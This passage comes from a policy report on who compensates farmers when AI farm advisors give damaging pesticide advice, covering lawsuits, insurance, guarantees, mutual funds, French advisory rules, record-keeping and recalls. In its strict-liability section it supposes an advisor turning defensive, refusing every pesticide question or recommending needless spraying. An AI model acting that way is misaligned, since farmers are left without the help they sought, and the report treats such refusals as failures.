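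In August 2018, a regional leader of a farmers' organisation made a similar complaint in Parbhani district and called for cheating charges against the department's director. NDTV's *Maharashtra Farmer Files Police Complaint For 'Wrong' Weather Forecast* (2018) adds that the state's chief minister had written to the central government in September 2017 to complain about a "false" rainfall forecast.

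Police said in 2017 that they were looking into the first complaint. No charges, findings or compensation have been publicly reported from either complaint, and it is unclear whether the police closed them.

The farmers alleged collusion but did not show it. Their published case was that the forecast was wrong and that input sellers gained when farmers sowed early, but sellers would also have gained from an honest mistake. A forecaster who is equally likely to predict too much rain or too little has a one in four chance of predicting too much two years in a row. Stronger evidence would be payments, messages from sellers, or a long run of forecasts that were too wet just before sowing. A cheating charge would also require proof that officials deliberately deceived farmers.

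Still, the farmers had a practical reason to go to the police. They couldn't get the department's internal records themselves, but investigators could have demanded them.

### Why the farmer may be the one who pays a fine

Following an AI advisor can also get a farmer into legal trouble. Farmers Business Network warns Norm's users that federal and state law prohibit using a pesticide in a way its label doesn't allow. The law regulates how people use the product, so a farmer who sprays onions with an unsuitable herbicide can break the law even if an AI recommended the spray. The person spraying has the label and makes the final decision, and an inspector can find the sprayed field much more easily than the source of the advice.

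AI Standard of Care, a website without named authors, describes fines for farmers and possible criminal charges for knowing violations. An American farmer usually faces less risk than this suggests for a first mistake, because federal law normally requires a written warning or an earlier citation before the government can fine a farmer. State rules may differ.

China's pesticide regulations allow fines of up to 10,000 yuan for individuals who don't follow the label, so the farmer in Chuzhou who lost his crop could in theory also have been fined. India's Insecticides Act of 1968, by contrast, exempts farmers who use pesticides on land they cultivate themselves.

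A neighbour can also make a claim if the spray drifts. Precision Farming Dealer explains that both the person who sprayed and the platform that recommended spraying could be liable. But the neighbour will usually find it easier to sue the farmer than the software company, especially if the company's contract makes the farmer cover its costs.

Some places also regulate the adviser. California, for example, licenses pest control advisers. Farmers Business Network tells users in California and seven other states not to use Norm. It doesn't explain why, but licensing rules may be one reason. Such rules can prevent some bad advice, but they don't by themselves compensate a farmer who has lost a crop.

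### Whom the onion grower could sue

Her loss could lead to claims against several people and organisations, each with a different obstacle.

| Actor | Most plausible legal route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Company or charity that offers the AI advisor | Negligent advice, or product liability in the EU | Disclaimers and proof of carelessness; in the EU, the exclusion for professional property |
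| Developer of the AI model | Product liability in the EU, for a defective component | Showing that the model caused the error, not the deployer's documents or instructions |
| Institute that wrote the crop guide | Negligent advice | It wrote for the public, not for her; information isn't a product in the EU |
| Government that runs an advisor | Negligent advice | State immunity; in India, no consumer claim for a free service |
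| Field agent who read out the answer, or the agent's employer | Negligent advice | Showing that the agent should have spotted the error |
| Shop that sold the herbicide | Consumer law or negligent advice | Proving what the dealer recommended or knew about the crop |
| Herbicide manufacturer | Negligent advice, if its own adviser recommended the use | The product worked as its label described |
| The grower herself | A fine for breaking pesticide rules, or a neighbour's claim over drift | Following an AI's advice is usually no defence |

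## What would get farmers compensated and keep advisers careful?

A farmer with a valid legal claim can still lose money by bringing it. Suppose she has lost $300, has a 30% chance of winning and would spend $200 on the case. She would recover $90 on average, so suing would leave her an average of $110 worse off. If 10,000 farmers each lost $300 by following the same bad advice, they would lose $3 million in total, but none would gain by suing alone. The deployer could expect to pay nothing, so it would save no money by preventing the error.

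A claim is worth bringing only if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of the case. To break even on a $300 loss, this farmer needs either a 67% chance of winning or a procedure that costs her no more than $90.

### Claims that farmers bring together

Farmers who bring a claim together can share the cost of lawyers and an agronomist's report. Suppose those shared costs are $100,000, and collecting each farmer's own evidence costs another $20. Each farmer's average recovery of $90 then leaves $70 toward the shared costs, so the case becomes worth bringing with about 1,430 farmers. If all 10,000 join, they recover $900,000 on average and spend $300,000. A deployer that expects such a claim has a good reason to spend $50,000 on checking herbicides against their labels.

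But the group still has a 70% chance of losing and having to pay the $300,000, so a law firm, a donor or a farmers' organisation has to carry that risk. The deployer's terms may also forbid group claims, as Digital Green's do.

A farmers' organisation can help before anyone sues. It can compare its members' chats, notice that, say, 40 members received the same recipe, and ask the deployer to pay. It can also negotiate better terms before recommending an app. But some of these organisations also sell inputs. In France, cooperatives have 60% of the pesticide market, according to *Bilan de la séparation des activités de vente et de conseil*, by two members of parliament, Potier and Travert (2023). A cooperative that sells pesticides may not want to expose bad advice that increased its sales.

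An ombudsman could let farmers seek compensation at almost no cost. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for bank customers. Financial firms fund it, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A farming version could employ agronomists and require deployers to hand over their logs. It would also need the power to apply one decision to everyone who received the same advice, because 10,000 separate complaints would overwhelm it. No such ombudsman seems to exist for AI farm advice.

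### What crop insurance leaves out

Crop insurance usually doesn't cover losses from a wrong treatment. The US federal programme covers losses from natural causes such as drought, insects and disease, but not from negligence or poor farming practice. An insurer might accept an agronomist's opinion that a practice was sound, but is unlikely to accept a chatbot's.

India's national scheme also excludes preventable losses. For major crops, it compares the average yield in a small area with a threshold and pays every insured farmer there the same share of the insured sum:

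share paid = (threshold − average yield) / threshold

Suppose the threshold is 80% of the normal yield. If a bad recipe kills the crops of one farmer in ten, the average falls only to 90% and nobody gets anything. If it kills the crops of three farmers in ten, the average falls to 70% and every insured farmer gets 12.5%, including those with healthy fields. The scheme might pay out after a widespread error even if nobody realised that advice had caused the losses, but the farmers who lost everything would get very little.

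An adviser's liability insurance means there is money to collect if a farmer wins her case. She still has to prove that case, because the insurance pays only when the adviser is legally liable or the insurer agrees to settle. The insurer may also require tests before it offers cover, which could make a deployer more careful.

AI advisors are harder to insure than individual dealers because one error can produce thousands of claims at once. A policy with a $1 million limit would cover only a third of the $3 million loss.

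### A guarantee that repaid farmers

Insurers can design policies specifically for losses from following advice. The Alex C. Walker Foundation's *Risk Management (crop) Insurance for Reducing Fertilizer Runoff & Water Pollution* describes an addition to American crop insurance that was meant to cover any yield corn growers lost after following university fertilizer recommendations.

A related American programme, the BMP (best management practice) Challenge, guaranteed the farmer's income instead. Agflex's *Optimizing Net Returns with Nitrogen Efficiency for Corn Production* (2014) reports what it paid. Each farmer followed the recommended practice on most of a field and their usual practice on one strip. At harvest, the farmer and a crop adviser compared that strip with the strips beside it. If the recommended practice had earned less, even after counting savings on fertilizer or tillage,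 the programme paid the farmer the difference for the whole field.

| Practice, 2000–2013 | Fields | Average change in net return per acre | Total paid to farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University fertilizer rates | 174 | −$12.16 | $147,786 |
| Reduced tillage | 77 | −$36.30 | $129,788 |
| Fertilizer deliberately set below university rates | 100 | −$36.50 | $347,595 |

More than half of the $625,169 went to farmers who had agreed to use less fertilizer than the universities advised, so that money didn't compensate them for wrong advice. But farmers who followed the university rates also lost money on average. Agflex attributes the losses to heavy rain, high corn prices and unfamiliar methods. The farmers were volunteers and each field had only one comparison strip, so the results don't prove that the university rates were too low, but they do give the universities a reason to check. Guarantees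 have this advantage in general, because whoever pays for the losses also learns which advice is losing money.

Comparing plots on the same farm, as in the Busia trials, helps show whether advice caused a loss. In a survey, 27 of 28 participants considered the method fair. However, farmers completed the programme on only 52% of the acres enrolled from 2010 to 2013, partly because of floods and technical mistakes.

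Guarantees cost money even when the advice is harmless. Yields vary within a field, so the recommended practice will sometimes do worse by chance. If it makes no real difference, and chance differences in net return follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, then

average payment = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

If σ is $30 an acre, the guarantee costs about $12 an acre even if the advice does no harm. Farmers who happen to do better don't pay in an equal amount. The BMP Challenge asked them for a third of their fertilizer savings, up to $6 an acre.

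On a one-hectare farm, sending someone to weigh two harvests could cost more than the loss. A deployer could instead offer the guarantee to a random sample of a few hundred users. Those farmers would be protected, and their results would show whether the advice was losing other users money. The sample would have to include people whose crops failed completely, since they are the easiest to lose track of.

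Sellers can also use a guarantee for marketing. Growers Edge, which administers guarantees for farm retailers, promotes such warranties on its blog as a way for retailers to improve their brand. The company also describes projects in which nitrogen use fell by 3.5% while yields held steady or rose. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, paid for part of the guarantee. If a farmer has to buy a product to get the guarantee, the adviser still has a reason to recommend that product.

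### An Italian fund that doesn't ask who was at fault

Maize growers in north-east Italy have a mutual fund, which members pay into and which compensates those with losses. Members have to follow an official pest bulletin's instructions to use insecticide only where pests are likely to do enough damage to justify it. *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides* reports that the fund covered an average of 47,558 hectares in 2015 and 2016. It cost members about €3.30 per hectare, roughly a tenth of the price of a soil insecticide. It collected €160,335 and paid out €83,863.

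A member whose seedlings die from a soil pest doesn't have to prove the bulletin was wrong. The fund pays up to €250 per hectare for resowing and another €250 for the lower yield from late sowing. It also covers members' mistakes in applying the method, such as underestimating how much of a field has wireworms.

The fund makes it safer to recommend waiting. An adviser who fears blame for an outbreak has a reason to tell everyone to spray, but the fund pays if a member doesn't spray and the pest arrives. One calculation for 100 hectares assumes that pests ruin four of them, at a loss of €500 each. Treating all 100 would cost €4,000, while paying for the fund and accepting the damage would cost €2,500.

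The fund works because serious damage is rare and an inspector can see it. Its covered causes include bad weather, soil pests, diseases and wild animals, but not a herbicide that kills the crop, so a fund with the same rules would have paid nothing to Wu, the sesame farmer in Chuzhou. It also wouldn't cover the hidden cost of too much fertilizer.

Climate-ADAPT's *Creating a Mutual Fund to financially support farmers in North-East Italy* (2025) describes Agrifondo, a fund that adds cover for plant diseases to members' weather insurance. According to Climate-ADAPT, members also get weekly bulletins and free advice when they make a claim. Such a fund has a financial reason to give good advice, because it pays when members lose their crops.

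### Could a fund cover mistakes by AI advisors?

A no-fault fund for AI advice could be cheap if it rejected most claims for losses the advice didn't cause. Suppose an advisor has a million users, and its mistakes ruin a $300 crop for one in 1,000 of them. Compensating all 1,000 would cost $300,000, or 30 cents per user. But suppose another 50,000 users, or 5%, lose a $300 crop to drought, pests or something else, and all of them file claims. If the fund wrongly accepted one in 50 of those claims, it would pay another 1,000 people and its cost would double.

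To stay manageable, the fund could begin with confirmed errors. Once an agronomist had established that a recipe kills sesame, the fund could use the logs to identify the farmers who had received it. Those farmers could send a photo of the field and the receipt for the chemical, and get a fixed payment per hectare. Farmers with less obvious losses would still need another remedy.

Claims may also rise as more people hear about a fund. France has a fund that compensates people for harm to their health from pesticides, though not for lost crops, and its claims have increased at an unprecedented rate, according to a bill in the Sénat.

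The table compares the remedies. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Who pays | What the farmer has to show | When money might arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group claim | Deployer | Fault, reliance, cause and her own loss | After years |
| Deal through a farmers' organisation | Deployer | Enough to persuade the deployer | In weeks or months |
| Ombudsman | Deployer | The advice and the loss; the ombudsman can get the logs | In months |
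| Crop insurance | Insurer | A covered cause, or a low average yield in the area | After harvest |
| Adviser's liability insurance | Adviser's insurer | That the adviser is legally liable | In months or years |
| Guarantee with a comparison strip | Sponsor of the guarantee | A lower return than on the strip | After harvest |
| Farmers' mutual fund | Fellow farmers | Covered damage, and that she followed the rules | After an inspection |
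| No-fault fund for AI advice | Deployers, donors or government | A confirmed faulty answer and the damage | In weeks |

An ombudsman or a no-fault fund suits a poor farmer best when a crop is ruined, because she does not have to pay for a case in advance. A guarantee for a sample of users is more promising for hidden losses because someone measures the harvest. None of these schemes helps a farmer who needs money to replant next week unless it makes an emergency payment before finishing its investigation.

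### Licences and written recommendations

Some rules apply before anyone loses a crop. California licenses its pest control advisers and requires a written recommendation from one before a farmer can use certain high-risk pesticides. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer add that private firms that apply pesticides generally want such a recommendation for any job because they worry about liability. A second business therefore has a reason to read the advice before spraying starts.

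Nobody seems to have measured how much these rules improve the advice. In the early California study, the gap in spending between salespeople's clients and other growers shrank in the years after licensing began. But other things also changed, and the study had no comparison group without licences. The survey of Ugandan dealers can't isolate the effect of certification either.

Written recommendations are useful mainly because they preserve evidence. A farmer with a signed sheet can prove what the adviser told her, and a regulator can check the advice against the pesticide label. Licensing also lets the regulator penalise an adviser by revoking the licence. Neither rule removes the conflict of interest when an adviser also sells pesticides. When California introduced its licences in 1971, legislators considered separating the two jobs, but the bill failed.

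Article 15 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/2115 requires member states to provide farm advisory services and ensure that the advice is impartial and the advisers have no conflict of interest. The rule applies only to services in those countries' farm-policy plans. An AI advisor that a government offered under such a plan would have to comply, but a dealer's own chatbot might not. There is no good estimate of how much the rule has changed advice.

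### France separated sales from advice, then partly reversed course

From January 2021, a French company could sell pesticides or advise on their use, but not both. Farmers also had to get independent "strategic advice", usually twice in five years, which included a plan for using less pesticide. They needed proof of this advice to renew the certificate that allows them to use pesticides. Day-to-day advice on a particular pest was optional, but an adviser who gave it had to record the product, pest, field, area and dose.

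The government had expected the big cooperatives to keep advising and leave sales to others, but Potier and Travert found that only two cooperatives did. Independent advice grew, with 36 new approved organisations in the year to May 2023, but not enough to meet demand.

Many sellers kept advising farmers orally. Officials knew this, but inspectors couldn't prove it because there were no documents. The rule may have made some advice harder to check by giving sellers a reason not to write it down.

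Potier and Travert judged that the reform's effect on pesticide use was probably weak and impossible to measure precisely. France's main indicator rose by 17% in 2020, before the separation, and provisional figures showed a fall of about 3% in 2021. But changes in pests, prices and stockpiling can move the indicator by more than that, and France banned some of the most toxic chemicals in the same period. We can learn little from this result about what a well-enforced separation would achieve, because many sellers ignored this one.

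A law of August 2025 lifted the ban on doing both. *Arrêté portant modification des arrêtés du 16 octobre 2020 relatifs aux modalités* (2025), a government order, then removed the separation from the standards companies must meet for certification. Farmers no longer need strategic advice to renew their certificates, according to *Comprendre la loi Duplomb et ses conséquences sur le Certiphyto*, a note from the regional agriculture office DRAAF Bretagne. Advisers still can't have links with pesticide manufacturers, though DRAAF Grand Est (2025), another regional office, lists exceptions for companies that make only products such as biological controls or low-risk pesticides.

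The government also planned rules on conflicts of interest. Ministère de l'agriculture's *Participation du public* (2026) describes a draft decree that would ban companies from basing strategic advisers' pay on pesticide sales. It would also generally bar those advisers from working in sales, unless the company is too small to employ a full-time adviser. Companies already approved for strategic advice would have 12 months to comply.

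These rules cover long-term plans but not week-to-week decisions about what to spray. In its summary of the public consultation, the Ministère de l'agriculture notes that two respondents objected to this. Another respondent asked for separate accounts and a ban on paying for advice out of pesticide profits. The ministry answered that stronger measures like these would restore the separation that parliament had just removed.

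The French experience is a reason to prioritize record-keeping rules for AI advisors over rules about who owns them. A ban on seller-owned apps could remove an obvious conflict of interest, but a seller could still supply the documents an app draws on or pay for the questions it suggests. Regulators can enforce a ban only if they can see what the advisor recommends and who pays for it.

### A copy for the farmer and a record for the investigator

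CABI, an intergovernmental organisation for agricultural research, warns in its *Risk and Ethics Assessment and the GAIA Ethics Toolkit* (2025) that AI farm advisors often have no clear arrangement for who is responsible when something goes wrong. It planned to launch a full set of checklists for developers in early 2027. CABI's *Mitigating risks and maximizing benefits of generative AI in agricultural advisory* lists independent audits and complaint procedures among the steps, with the most severe harm handled first. These steps are sensible, but a developer can ignore a checklist unless a funder, regulator or court enforces it.

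A more enforceable rule would require the deployer to give the farmer a copy of every recommendation to buy or apply an input. The French form is a good model. The copy should name the crop, pest, active ingredient, dose, area and date, and include the deployer's name and a number to call. A farmer who uses a voice line could get it as a text message.

The farmer could also show the copy in the shop. A dealer who reads "fomesafen, sesame" could stop the sale, and can't easily claim later not to have known the crop. The dealer might instead try to sell something more expensive, so the copy should also name a cheaper adequate product where there is one.

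The deployer should keep its own copy of each answer, along with the model version, instructions and documents used to produce it. It should keep these records for at least two growing seasons, a reasonable minimum because some herbicides damage the next crop. The records contain private information about a farmer's debts, land and problems, so the deployer shouldn't use them for sales or let a dealer browse them.

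Independent auditors need those records and a list of everyone who gives the deployer money, staff or free documents, including suppliers. Audits should have consequences. For example, a ministry could suspend an advisor that recommends banned products, and a donor could hold back part of its grant until the deployer fixes the problem.

### Recalling bad advice

When a deployer confirms a dangerous error, it should warn everyone who received the advice, as a carmaker warns owners about faulty brakes. Farmers who already have the bad recipe may still have the chemical and use it, and correcting the software protects only those who ask afterwards.

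Speed makes a large difference. Suppose farmers act on advice after five days on average, and those who haven't yet acted are equally likely to do so on any given day. The share who can still avoid the harm after *t* days is

share still to act = e^(−*t*/5)

A warning after one day would reach 82% of affected farmers in time, but a warning after two weeks would reach only 6%. Waiting for a cluster of complaints is therefore too slow for most recalls. A nightly check of recommendations against the pesticide register could catch some errors before any crops die.

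India already has much of the technology. Press Information Bureau's *The Kisan Sarathi Platform* (2026) describes a government service that connects farmers with human experts, stores their past questions and can send alerts by location. Of the 29.5 million farmers registered in June 2026, 28.9 million had signed up at a local farm science centre and only 21,517 through the mobile app. A recall that appeared only in an app could miss nearly everyone, so a service like this would need to use calls, text messages and village visits.

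The warning should be specific enough for a farmer to act on. "Don't spray fomesafen on sesame" is better than "some answers may have been inaccurate". The warning should also tell farmers who have already sprayed what to do, including which crops not to plant next, and how to claim compensation.

A deployer may hesitate to send a recall notice because it looks like an admission of fault. American courts generally don't let people use a safety repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, and lawmakers could protect recall notices similarly. A deployer that knew about an error and stayed silent should not get that protection.

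Farmers would start to ignore warnings if they received too many. A call is justified if the advice recommended an unregistered product or a tenfold dose, but a slightly late planting date can be corrected in the next ordinary message.

### One organisation that pays first

A farmer can't tell whether a bad answer came from the speech software, the crop guide or the language model. Each supplier can blame the others while she waits. A simpler rule would make the deployer compensate her first and then recover the money from whichever supplier caused the error. The deployer chose the suppliers and has the contracts and logs, so it can investigate more cheaply than she can.

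This works only if the farmer knows who the deployer is, and nobody has publicly confirmed even which app Wu used. For a general chatbot, the company that offers it to the public should count as the deployer, even if that company never intended to advise farmers.

The deployer may have low bargaining power too. A small charity's contract with a large model developer may bar it from recovering any of the $300 it pays a farmer. The rule would then protect the farmer by moving the loss to a charity that might not survive it. To prevent this, governments and large donors could negotiate shared terms for many deployers, or require model developers to accept responsibility for specific faults.

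### Would strict liability end free advice?

Under strict liability, the deployer pays for harm from bad advice even if it took reasonable care. Critics can argue that this would close useful free services. Suppose a charity runs a free advisor that earns a million farmers an extra $10 each and ruins crops worth $300,000. The farmers gain $10 million, but the charity receives none of that gain and would have to pay for all of the damage. If the charity shut the service down, farmers as a group would be much worse off.

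This is a strong objection to unlimited liability for every disappointing harvest. It is weaker against a limited rule for errors a deployer can check for, such as a banned product, a crop not listed on the label or a dose above the legal maximum. In the example, full compensation would cost 30 cents per user. A government or donor that values the service could pay this as part of the running costs, and a cap on each claim would make the total easier to insure.

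Liability could also make the advice defensive. An advisor might refuse every pesticide question, or recommend spraying whenever it was unsure. The unnecessary spraying would be worse if the deployer had to pay for pest outbreaks but not for unneeded sprays. Limiting strict liability to checkable errors avoids most of this defensiveness, because a reasonable recommendation to wait wouldn't count as an error. A fund like the Italian one could cover losses when waiting turns out badly.

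Some defensive advice would remain, and a farmer who gets no help with a caterpillar outbreak can lose as much as one who is told the wrong pesticide dose. Auditors should therefore count refusals and useless referrals as failures, and check whether the call centre that farmers are sent to answers their calls.

### When the field agent gets the blame

Human review can make advice safer, but it also gives the deployer someone to blame. Suppose a field agent reviews 600 AI drafts a month, six of which are dangerous, and catches five of them. The agent has done good work but still approves one dangerous answer a month. At $300 each, these mistakes would cost $3,600 a year, which may be more than the agent earns.

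The agent usually didn't choose the model, write the crop guide or set the number of drafts. An agent who has to pay for mistakes might reject every uncertain draft, or approve drafts and hope nobody checks. The farmer would gain little either way, since the agent couldn't afford to compensate her.

The deployer should therefore pay for errors that its agents approve, except perhaps when an agent deliberately harms a farmer or takes a bribe. It should store both the draft and the agent's version so that an investigator can see whether the mistake was in the draft or added by the agent. It should give agents enough time and let them reject drafts without losing pay. It can test the review by inserting drafts with known errors and counting how many the agents catch, as long as those drafts never reach farmers.

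Agents still need some responsibility for their own conduct. If an agent tells a farmer to double the dose because a shop pays a commission, the AI draft is no excuse. The agent should be retrained or dismissed, but the deployer should compensate the farmer.

### What disclosure can do when there is only one shop

Telling farmers about a sponsor may achieve little. Labels made only a small difference in the e-book experiment, and a farmer who owes money to the only shop in the village may understand the conflict of interest and still have to buy there.

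Disclosure can still help the farmer if other people act on it. With a public list of payments, an auditor can choose which brands to test, and a ministry can see which contracts to question. A farmers' organisation could use the list to arrange a bulk purchase from another supplier. The list should cover every payment, or sellers may switch to payments they can still keep secret, as India's insurance agents did.

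Some protections work even when a farmer has only one shop to buy from. The deployer can name the active ingredient before any brand, give the lowest effective dose and tell her when she doesn't need to buy anything. If the village shop sells only one suitable pesticide, she can still save money by knowing the right dose or learning that the pest isn't bad enough to spray.
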